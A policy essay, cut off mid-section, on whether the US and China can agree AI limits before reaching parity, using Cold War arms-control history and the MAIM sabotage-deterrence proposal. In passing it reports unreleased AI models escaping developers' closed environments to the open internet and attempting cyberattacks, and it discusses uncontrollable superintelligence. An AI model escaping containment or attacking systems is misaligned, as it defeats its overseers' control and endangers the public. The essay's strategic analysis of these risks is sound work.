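# Whether the United States and China can reach an AI agreement without parity

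## The Cold War pattern and what would have to carry over to AI

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States is ahead. The usual precedent for an agreement between such rivals is the pair of nuclear accords that Washington and Moscow signed in 1972, when each could destroy the other and neither could change that. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and early 1960s to call for a new détente built on AI arms control. In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of one, though the American and Chinese presidents have since discussed AI at summits. An agreement is difficult because there may be no level of AI capability at which the side ahead would stop and the side behind would settle.

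Frontier AI means the most capable systems in existence, including those their developers have not released. The capability gap, or lead, is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's. People usually measure it in months, and estimates of the present gap differ. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. If that happens, a country a few months ahead might extend its lead rather than lose it. Many writers on the rivalry also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy.

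### An offer made under monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it first offered to give them up. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, with automatic punishment for violators. The problem was the order of the steps, because the United States would remain the only country with the bomb until the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. The United States would then eliminate its stockpile (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

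Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counter-proposal five days later. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan before the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. He warned that "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". On 31 December ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since Moscow held a veto in the Security Council, the plan went no further. A Department of Energy history calls it "a dead letter by early 1947".

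Besides the American monopoly, there was the obstacle that the Department of Energy's account stresses, Moscow's unwillingness to give up its veto. But documents from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* make it hard to believe that a better-drafted plan, even one that left the veto alone, would have succeeded. Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but he had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Four decades later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up America's. This is a late recollection, but the date of the crash programme supports it.

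### The agreements of 1972

Washington and Moscow did reach one nuclear agreement while the United States was well ahead, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In that decade, The New Republic put American superiority at "approximately 3 or 4 to 1". The treaty stopped tests in the atmosphere but left both countries free to test underground.

Limits on the missiles themselves took nine more years. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why missile defences were destabilising; the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 ended the first plan for negotiations, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not open until November 1969. The two governments signed the two resulting agreements in Moscow on 26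 May 1972.

The Interim Agreement froze missile launchers for five years. Neither side could start building new fixed silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Either could add launch tubes for submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), up to a ceiling, but only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, limited each country to defending two areas, at least 1,300 kilometres apart, with 100 interceptors in each (State Department 1972).

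The launcher limits below come from the treaty text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) and the summary in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The bomber figures are from the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which Henry Kissinger's office prepared for the summit.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
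| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Missile interceptors, ceiling | 200 | 200 |
| Heavy bombers (outside the agreement) | about 450 | about 190 |

Adding silos to submarine tubes at their starting levels gives 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement froze an even worse ratio, a Soviet advantage of four to one in missile payload, according to the Office of the Historian. Kissinger's office had prepared a reply to such criticism, saying that the United States was ahead in warheads and had more than twice as many heavy bombers, and that the agreement stopped Soviet programmes while leaving American ones alone. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint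 Chiefs of Staff, saw "relative" parity. All three could defend their view because the balance depended on what they counted.

### Parity and mutual vulnerability

Those ratios did not show whether either country could survive a war. Parity is rough equality of capability between two rivals, and one checks for it by comparing their arsenals. Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do the other unacceptable harm whatever the other does, and it does not require equal forces. To test for it, one works out what each side would have left after the other's best attack, and whether the attacker could bear the retaliation.

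The 1972 limits on missile defence show how little the difference in launchers mattered on this second test. Even if each of the 200 interceptors each side was allowed had stopped everything fired from one launcher, they would have countered only about one in nine American launchers or one in twelve Soviet ones. Each side therefore left a path open for the other's retaliatory missiles, which is the purpose the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* gives for the treaty.

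Even before the Soviet Union reached parity, the United States also faced losses that its lead in missiles could not prevent. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson listed 934 American ICBMs in 1966 and between 310 and 364 Soviet ones. McNamara expected the Soviet total to reach at most 1,000 by 1971, still slightly below the American total. The memorandum nevertheless estimated that a war in 1971 would kill 28 percent of Americans, even if the United States struck first.

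Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, made this possible. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) called the American version "assured destruction" and contrasted it with a first-strike capability, the power to eliminate the victim's means of retaliation. To be safe from retaliation, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of the victim's nuclear weapons at once. American planners made that hopeless by spreading their weapons among 1,000 underground Minuteman silos, 41 submarines (most of them hidden underwater at any time), and about 600 bombers (about 40 percent of them on high alert).

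McNamara's memorandum to Johnson also compared the ten-year costs of Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. A thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. For a thousand pounds that would work and survive a heavy Soviet attack, Minuteman cost $62 million and Polaris $31.8 million, which made submarines the less expensive way to keep a usable arsenal, though not to build a large one.

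Equal forces can leave both sides insecure. If two states kept identical arsenals in a few known silos, whichever fired first might disarm the other. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets, increased this danger. McNamara's planners worried about a Soviet missile carrying six warheads because an attacker could use one such missile to destroy several of its opponent's.

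Parity may have mattered in 1972. By then the Soviet buildup had erased the American lead in launchers, so the two sides were both vulnerable and roughly equal when they signed, and one case cannot show which condition mattered more. The US Senate approved the Interim Agreement only with a demand that later agreements set roughly equal limits for the two countries. In 1974 Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*), but by 1979, according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he held that American superiority had been valuable.

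Each government had something under way that the other wanted to stop. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, describe a White House that wanted to halt the growth of Soviet missiles, doubted that Congress would keep paying for missile defence, and hoped for a diplomatic success during an unpopular war in Vietnam. Moscow wanted to restrict an American defensive system that was, at least on paper, much more capable than its own. Mutual vulnerability did not supply these motives, but it made stopping at unequal numbers tolerable.

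### What an AI counterpart would need

Much of the 1972 bargain depended on each side being able to count the other's weapons from outside. Silos and submarines were large enough to see by satellite. The agreements allowed each country to verify compliance this way, and barred both from interfering with the other's satellites or using deliberate concealment. They mostly left out what the two sides could not count. American negotiators had proposed limits on testing and deploying MIRVs (missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads), which they thought they could verify. The Soviet side wanted to limit production instead, but refused the on-site inspection that a production limit would have required. So the agreements capped launchers but not warheads, and the number of warheads grew.

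An AI agreement would likewise need a quantity that outsiders can measure and that tracks what a country's AI can do. Compute is the natural candidate because it depends on physical things. Ferguson lists advanced chip factories, lithography machines and electricity among the constraints on the AI race. Algorithms and trained models are information, which satellites cannot photograph. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so entangled that monitoring would have to reach into a state's military and economic secrets. A treaty that capped chips but not algorithms would have roughly the same gap as the 1972 treaty, because each side could improve its algorithms much as the superpowers added warheads.

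Counting would matter less if more capability made little difference past some level. Nuclear weapons had such a level. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on American planning gives the Pentagon's estimates that 100 one-megaton warheads delivered in retaliation would kill 15 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry, and that 200 would raise those shares only to 21 and 72 percent. Warheads beyond that added still less. A state with several hundred survivable warheads could therefore let its rival have more. The AI equivalent would be a level of capability beyond which a larger lead gives little additional power over the other side. Recursive self-improvement would make such a level less likely, since each advance would bring the next one sooner.

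The laggard, meaning the state behind at the AI frontier, would also need a survivable means of retaliation. Whatever the leader's AI could do, the laggard would have to remain able to inflict damage that the leader would not accept. That damage could come from sources other than AI, such as China's existing nuclear forces, provided that American AI could not find or disable them, or attacks on the leader's data centres. A danger that threatened both countries might affect their calculations similarly, although it would not involve retaliation.

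Each side would also have to know all this about the other. McNamara announced the size of American forces in public speeches and gave Congress estimates of what they could do, because a deterrent works only on an enemy who believes in it. Even so, McNamara's memorandum noted that each superpower saw the other's forces as a potential first-strike threat, and he admitted in 1967 that Washington could not be certain whether Moscow was seeking a first-strike capability. The United States could tolerate that doubt because it could retaliate either way. In AI, a government may not know what its rival has built or what the rival could do with it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, since a state that wrongly expects to lose its deterrent has as much reason to attack first as one that is right.

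Nuclear negotiators also had time. Kissinger's office estimated that Soviet shipyards were building eight or nine missile submarines a year and that the United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978. Such hardware changed slowly enough that a five-year freeze still mattered in its fifth year. People measure the gap in AI capability in months, so the balance that an AI agreement was meant to preserve could change while diplomats were still drafting it.

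People who doubt that AI meets these requirements, or who think that something else could do the same work, have taken five main positions on what the two countries should do:

- Wait for parity, on the view that a leader has little reason to stop and a laggard little reason to freeze its own inferiority until the gap has closed.
- Rely on the threat of sabotage, so that any state bidding for AI dominance expects its rivals to wreck the attempt, an arrangement that its proponents call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).
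- Widen or use the lead, so that the United States either bargains from a stronger position or no longer needs China's consent.
- Rely on shared exposure to uncontrollable AI, since systems that people could not stop would endanger leader and laggard alike, however large the gap between them.
- Compensate the side that stays behind, by giving it access to AI, compute, income or a say in decisions in return for forgoing frontier development.

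## The case for waiting until the weaker side catches up

A limit on AI progress can set back the country that is catching up more than the one ahead. Suppose China is eight months behind the United States and gains half a month every month, so that it would draw level in sixteen months. If both countries agree today to hold progress to the same slow pace, and both comply, China stays just as far behind for as long as the treaty lasts. The United States gives up only speed, while China also gives up its chance to draw level. People who favor waiting conclude that China will not agree to serious limits until it has caught up.

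A ceiling on AI capability, unlike a limit on the speed of progress, lets the weaker side catch up. If neither country may go beyond today's best American model, China can keep working until it reaches that level. The 1972 ceiling on submarine launch tubes likewise left Moscow room to build. The leader makes the sacrifice under a ceiling, because it has to stop while its rival catches up. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger against limits that preserve the gap than against ceilings.

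### Comparable capability first

China Books Review's *Before parity* argued for waiting in April 2026, a month before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing. The American company Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model so good at finding exploitable flaws in software that the company let only selected organisations use it. The essay compares China to the Soviet Union and infers from nuclear history that "a credible conversation on governance and control" must wait until Beijing has comparable capabilities.

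Nuclear history supports this argument for limits on missiles, which came in 1972, but not for agreements in general, since the 1963 test ban came while the United States was far ahead. The essay's other reason for caution would remain even if Chinese models caught up. The essay cites Chinese espionage, cyberweapons planted in advance, and Anthropic's accusation in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models for an autonomous spying campaign.

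A better argument for expecting talks to follow parity concerns what the leader wants. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author takes part in unofficial meetings of Chinese and American experts, sets out two motives for talks that are weak while China is far behind and grow as the gap closes. If Washington restricts access to its most dangerous models and China does not restrict equivalent ones, terrorists and criminals can get them from China, and the American controls fail. And if Washington makes its companies pass safety reviews before releasing a model, Chinese companies gain ground unless they face reviews too.

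For the period before parity, the essay in China Books Review recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation". The United States should not rush to exploit a lead that is probably temporary, and should not offer cooperation too early either. It proposed that the May summit settle five principles:

- Washington would restate its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure, and its own commitment to refrain from the same.
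- When a new model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, there would be a "defensive catch-up period", presumably time for others to repair the weaknesses it could exploit.
- Beijing would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's.
- Deeper engagement would depend on measurable changes in China's conduct in cyberspace.
- Both governments would declare a joint interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, partly through stronger safeguards in hardware.

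In return for Chinese restraint, Washington could let Anthropic's Mythos model check the code of a negotiated list of important Chinese firms. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on how much the model could process for the firms.

The catch-up period is the most interesting of these, because it restrains whoever is ahead. For now that is the United States, so China would be promising to restrain itself only if it later took the lead. It could sign that without giving up its chance to catch up. Beijing seems less likely to accept the rest of the package. According to the essay, American politics is likely to swing back towards stricter controls on chip exports, which China would see as a breach of the understanding that the two presidents reached in Busan in October 2025. Washington would then be asking for restraint while delaying the catch-up that the essay treats as a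 condition for serious talks.

### A threat instead of a wait

One can accept this account of what China will refuse and still reject waiting. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) was written in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development at the frontier. Several unreleased models had broken out of companies' closed environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. The policy under discussion was pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. The paper argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it "permanently in second place", and that Washington should be ready to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal.

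A threat can succeed where an offer fails if it changes what Beijing expects from refusing. In the example above, China catches up in sixteen months if it refuses, which is better for it than any treaty that locks in the gap. A deal becomes attractive only if refusal looks worse, or at least less certain. Even then, if the treaty left China permanently second, the threat would have to outweigh the same objection that led Beijing to reject the offer, and Beijing would have every reason to escape the treaty later. That may be why the two ask for a mutual deal.

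Goldstein and Salib's earlier case for cooperation relied on China being close to the United States in AI, not on pressure. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) appeared in March 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and argued that collaboration was the rational American response. A month later, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed that both countries back a single leading laboratory. The 2025 argument is consistent with the case for waiting, since it treated Chinese progress as the reason to cooperate. The 2026 proposal is for a government that does not want to wait. Its obvious risk is that many Chinese commentators already think American talk of slowing down is a way of holding China back, and an explicit threat would give them better evidence for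 that view.

### What Chinese officials have said

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. He also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay two days later (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Because Amodei had combined the slowdown with tighter export controls, the ministry's reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a slowdown offered without them.

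The foreign ministry's comments were milder and did not make parity a condition of agreement. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

Chinese officials have been much more explicit about nuclear weapons. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that China would gladly join nuclear talks with Washington and Moscow if the United States came down to China's level. The United States had several thousand warheads and China a few hundred. In August 2025 Guo called it neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join three-way disarmament talks. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and can presumably do the United States great harm, but it has not accepted numerical limits while its arsenal is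 so much smaller. This is evidence against the view that mutual vulnerability alone will bring the weaker side into negotiations.

Fu's condition could be met if the United States cut back or if China built up. In AI, a leader cannot easily give up what its researchers have learned, but it can stop advancing and let the other side catch up.

China has also accepted a nuclear restriction while it was behind. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after conducting about 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty, but China has not announced a test since. The ban preserved the American advantage in test data but allowed China to build more warheads, and it has since built many. This suggests that Beijing objects most to limits that fix the size of its arsenal while it is behind.

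### What Chinese commentators have said

Commentators connect AI limits with containment more directly than officials do. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents American executives who want to slow down and American politicians who refuse to as two parts of one effort to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, doubted that any company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, saw zero-sum thinking in Washington's expectation that others will treat it as it would treat them. The newspaper chose these experts, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the Chinese government.

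Li Yuhua gives a fuller argument in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), whose title likens the American slowdown campaign to a famous banquet at which the host planned to kill his guest. Amodei had compared a speed limit on frontier AI to the American-Soviet arms talks. Li takes this comparison to imply that the United States can go a little slower for safety as long as China does not narrow the gap. A joint slowdown would probably need tests of models, monitoring of compute and outside verification. American companies already have standards for much of this, so theirs could become the international standards and restrict China's room to catch up. If China stays out, Li expects others to accuse it of shirking responsibility for AI safety.

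This is the speed-limit problem again, with verification added, and it can arise without bad faith. An American negotiator who cared only about safety might propose the same tests and monitoring, and they would still be hardest on the country that was further behind.

Geopolitechs describes Chinese experts who believe that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when the American lead in a technology is small, but relies on pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming. A Chinese strategist who believes this has two reasons to close the gap before negotiating, since a stronger China would get better terms and the United States would be more willing to talk.

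The Cold War can look like a warning. Mark Beall, formerly the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, met Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists in Beijing before the May summit. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls telling one of them that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, and being told in reply, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

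The remark could as easily be about the cost of the rivalry as about the treaties, so it is not clearly a warning that arms control helped bring down the Soviet Union and that China should avoid the same mistake. Beall does not say who made it or whether the speaker held office. The idea that arms control hurt the Soviet Union also fits poorly with the 1972 agreements, which left Moscow with more missile launchers than the United States and limited the American defences that worried it. Still, a Chinese official who believed it would have a reason to distrust arms control even at parity, because the Soviet Union was roughly equal to the United States when it signed.

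On the same trip, Beall saw evidence that his Chinese counterparts wanted to talk. They complained about export controls, limits on remote access to compute, and American blacklists of Chinese companies, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. Chris McGuire, a former American official who doubts that China would keep serious promises on AI safety, also acknowledges in CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing has long sought a dialogue. Together with the nuclear record, this suggests that China is willing to discuss AI while behind but unwilling to accept limits that would keep it there.

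### Would parity be enough?

Washington has not waited for parity to begin talking. An American official quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* said the "two A.I. superpowers" were going to start talking, even though the Chinese were "substantially behind us". The two governments have since agreed on further dialogue. In May the Carnegie Endowment saw a reason to try early, because Chinese models would probably soon have comparable capabilities and risks. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two sides to discuss pacing frontier AI development at their September dialogue.

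Beall goes further and argues that the lead makes a deal possible. He wants a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls, and below which the two countries would coordinate on AI weapons and runaway AI. He says the first official AI dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, "produced nothing because there was no leverage". But Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation spent much of that meeting criticising American restrictions, so Washington already had some leverage. American participants complained that China had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, and that the two sides had barely discussed frontier risks.

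Supporters of waiting can accept nearly all of this. *Before parity* itself favours practical steps in the meantime, such as extending the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to biological threats that AI makes worse. The supporters' claim is about limits on frontier development, which neither Beall's floor nor an exchange of views on safety would impose.

A more serious difficulty is that parity in AI may not last. The nuclear balance was fairly stable because extra warheads eventually added little. It is unclear whether AI progress will level off in the same way. If it does not, the two countries may reach parity for a few months and then separate again, perhaps before diplomats have agreed on an agenda. Matching one model is also easier than matching the frontier. *Before parity* cites Amodei's view that Chinese developers could replicate Mythos within six to twelve months,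 but American companies will keep advancing during that time. Software makers will also be fixing the flaws that Mythos finds. A Chinese equivalent that arrives a year later may therefore give Beijing less power than the original gave Washington, even if the two models score the same on every test.

The best reply is that talks need only comparable capability, and that a changing lead might help. If each government thinks it could be behind next year, each has some reason to want rules that restrain whoever is ahead, such as the reciprocal pause in *Before parity*. But this works only while both sides think the lead could switch. Once one of them expects its lead to keep growing, it has no reason to protect itself against falling behind.

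The leader may also prevent parity from arriving. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has stressed the importance of staying ahead of China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge, according to reports that Qi cites. McGuire, who rejects letting China catch up, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese development while placing only "modest constraints" on American AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* disputes that formula. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* said American technology controls could move toward either a transactional approach to China or robust enforcement, but judged a middle path more likely. If Washington chose enforcement and it worked, parity, the condition for serious talks, would keep getting further away.

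*alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on an effective altruism forum, tentatively proposes that neither country is likely to accept a subordinate position in AI. If that is right, the United States will resist parity for much the same reason that China insists on it, because a rival that has caught up may soon take the lead.

Those who favour waiting can answer that the leading country does not fully control how long its lead lasts. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949, regardless of what Washington wanted. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that American chip controls slowed China at first, but that Chinese companies then adapted and cut the gap to roughly six months. If such estimates are right, the wait could be short. But neither example helps the case for waiting if the American lead compounds, which could happen because AI systems may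 soon speed up their own improvement. The Soviet Union was pursuing a weapon whose basic design was already known.

A country that has been gaining on its rival may expect to overtake it, so China may be no more willing to accept limits at parity than it was when behind. Moscow was also gaining when it signed in 1972, but it did so partly to stop American missile defences. Today Chinese negotiators most want Washington to allow access to chips and compute and to end blacklisting. These concessions are worth most to a country that needs them to reach the frontier, so if China gets there without them while Washington waits, Washington will lose much of what it could have offered.

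Parity would also leave several Chinese objections unresolved. The experts in Geopolitechs worry that joint safety tests could become a channel for spying on Chinese companies, and would probably treat any inspection of a model's inner workings as crossing a red line, but promises are hard to verify without inspection. Some fear that a two-country arrangement would damage China's standing as a champion of the United Nations and of developing countries. Many doubt that an American commitment would survive Congress or the next election. With equal models, China would have as much to hide from inspectors, and perhaps more. It might care less if the United States broke its promise, since it could resume development from a stronger position.

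I would put more weight on these surviving objections than on the question of exactly how close the two countries must be.

Closing the gap would remove China's strongest reason to refuse limits on AI, but the two countries would still need a way to verify compliance and a reason to believe the limits would last.

The years before parity would not necessarily be calm, either. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China thinks it is, the more incentive it has to sabotage American AI. A policy of waiting therefore relies on China's restraint when that incentive is strongest.

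## The case that the threat of sabotage can replace parity

Waiting for parity is dangerous because the laggard is tempted to sabotage the leader's AI, but Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. China would then have bargaining power before its AI was as good as America's, because it would only need to be able to stop the United States from pulling away.

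### How a weaker state could stop a stronger one

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Suppose American companies are close to building it. If they can control it, Washington might use it to develop weapons much faster than China could respond, perhaps including some that would defeat China's nuclear deterrent. If they cannot control it, it may endanger everyone, including China. Beijing therefore has reason to stop the project even without knowing whether the companies can control it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that promises would change this. An American promise of peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example.

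Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that AI projects are easier to disrupt than to protect. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies had lax security in September 2025, when they wrote. Powerful states could also block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company that tried to fix all these weaknesses at once would lose ground to its competitors.

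If both claims are right, the country that is behind can stop the leader from pulling far ahead without matching its models. It needs good spies and hackers and, as a last resort, missiles, and China has all three. Each country would then be vulnerable to the other, though more narrowly than under nuclear deterrence, because each would be unable to protect its AI projects rather than its population.

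In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney questioned in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* whether superintelligence would let the leading country dominate. They estimated that China was only about six months behind and thought it could probably steal an American model. A commenter defending MAIM replied that if AI research sped up, a few months' lead could become a large gap in capability. The commenter also counted stealing a model as a kind of maiming, because it shrinks the leader's advantage. Theft would be better for China than other kinds of maiming, because China would gain the model as well as ending the United States' sole possession of it. But China would need chips to run a stolen model, and it has fewer than the United States.

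### What would keep sabotage from becoming war

Under MAIM, a state starts with espionage and can escalate to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a critic of the proposal, gives two reasons for escalating gradually. It gives the target a chance to back down, and it lets the attacker try milder measures first, since it may not know how well they will work.

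Hendrycks and his co-authors propose several measures to make this less dangerous:

- Governments would tell each other which AI projects they would treat as threats, and how they might respond.
- Developers would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Neither country would protect its AI projects so heavily that the other might see preparations for a breakaway.
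- Both would learn to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services.
- Both would accept verification, for example by letting the other confirm where chips are and by using AI to help inspect data centres.

The 1972 limits on missile defence are a precedent for something similar to deliberately leaving a valuable project exposed. But only a nuclear power could exploit a gap in missile defences, while weak computer security also lets in criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from such people, so they need companies to shut out everyone except a rival superpower, and it is hard to see how a company would do that.

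### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), a common term for mutual vulnerability between nuclear powers. The two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other's cities and industry | The other's AI project, with wider attacks in reserve |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
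| What it tries to prevent | An act, the launch of nuclear weapons | A development, superintelligence in one state's hands |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to reach the rival's project |
| How long its supporters expect to need it | Indefinitely | Some years, until verification can do more of the work |

Timing matters most, because a nuclear power with a second-strike capability can wait in a crisis, while a state that waits too long under MAIM may lose the power to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy.

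Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this description. They describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics are wrong to hold it to the standards of retaliation. They say sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, because the project still fails.

Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to answer an attack with. The point about anonymity also conflicts with another claim the two make, that early, limited attacks can show a rival it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack cannot do that. If an American training run fails and nobody knows why, the company will probably start it again. China would have to reveal its part for the warning to be understood, and it would then face whatever Washington chose to do in response.

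### Whether the threat would deter

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a fundamental objection to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research institute RAND. A state that halts its AI project under threat loses the project, as does a state that ignores the threat and is attacked. If those losses are about the same, a threatened state may as well continue and hope it is not attacked.

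Suppose sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the leader. If the leader carries on, it still has a one-in-five chance of success, so halting is the better choice only if the attacks would do other damage worth more than a fifth of the prize. If sabotage works only half the time, that damage must be worth more than half the prize. When the prize is lasting dominance over every rival, even a fifth of it is enormous, and attacks on a few data centres would probably do far less damage than that.

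Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which makes the forbidden act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which leaves the offender worse off even if the act succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, but Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects more often than it stops them, because developers can return to an earlier copy of a model and engineers can cut the power before an attack spreads. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. MAIM would then need to compensate with threats against other targets, which carry a much greater danger of war.

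Abecassis had also watched tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. Abecassis calls this a limited sample, and players in an exercise do not risk their own cities. Still, the same might plausibly happen if both governments adopted MAIM without an agreement.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals tie their threats to the most dangerous methods, the leader has a reason to choose safer ones. The leader must also spend money and effort on protection, which leaves less for research. And a state that ignores several warnings shows its rivals what it intends. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would continue in the face of such a response.

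Delay may also help the country that is behind more than this exchange suggests. If China is eight months behind and sabotage delays the United States by eight months while China's work continues, China catches up without having to destroy American AI. China could therefore get much of what it wants from attacks that fail to deter the United States. The United States would presumably notice this and sabotage China's AI work too.

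In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

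These are one analyst's guesses, and the second step may be too strict. Delaney counts that step as met only if attacks cause a delay, but a threat that worked perfectly would never lead to an attack. He recognises that Washington might choose not to race if it expected China to act and the United States to back down. Even so, someone who shares his general outlook should think MAIM is more likely than not to fail to restrain the United States.

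### Seeing the danger in time

A state cannot sabotage a project at the right moment unless it knows roughly how far along the project is. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither government is likely to know this reliably.

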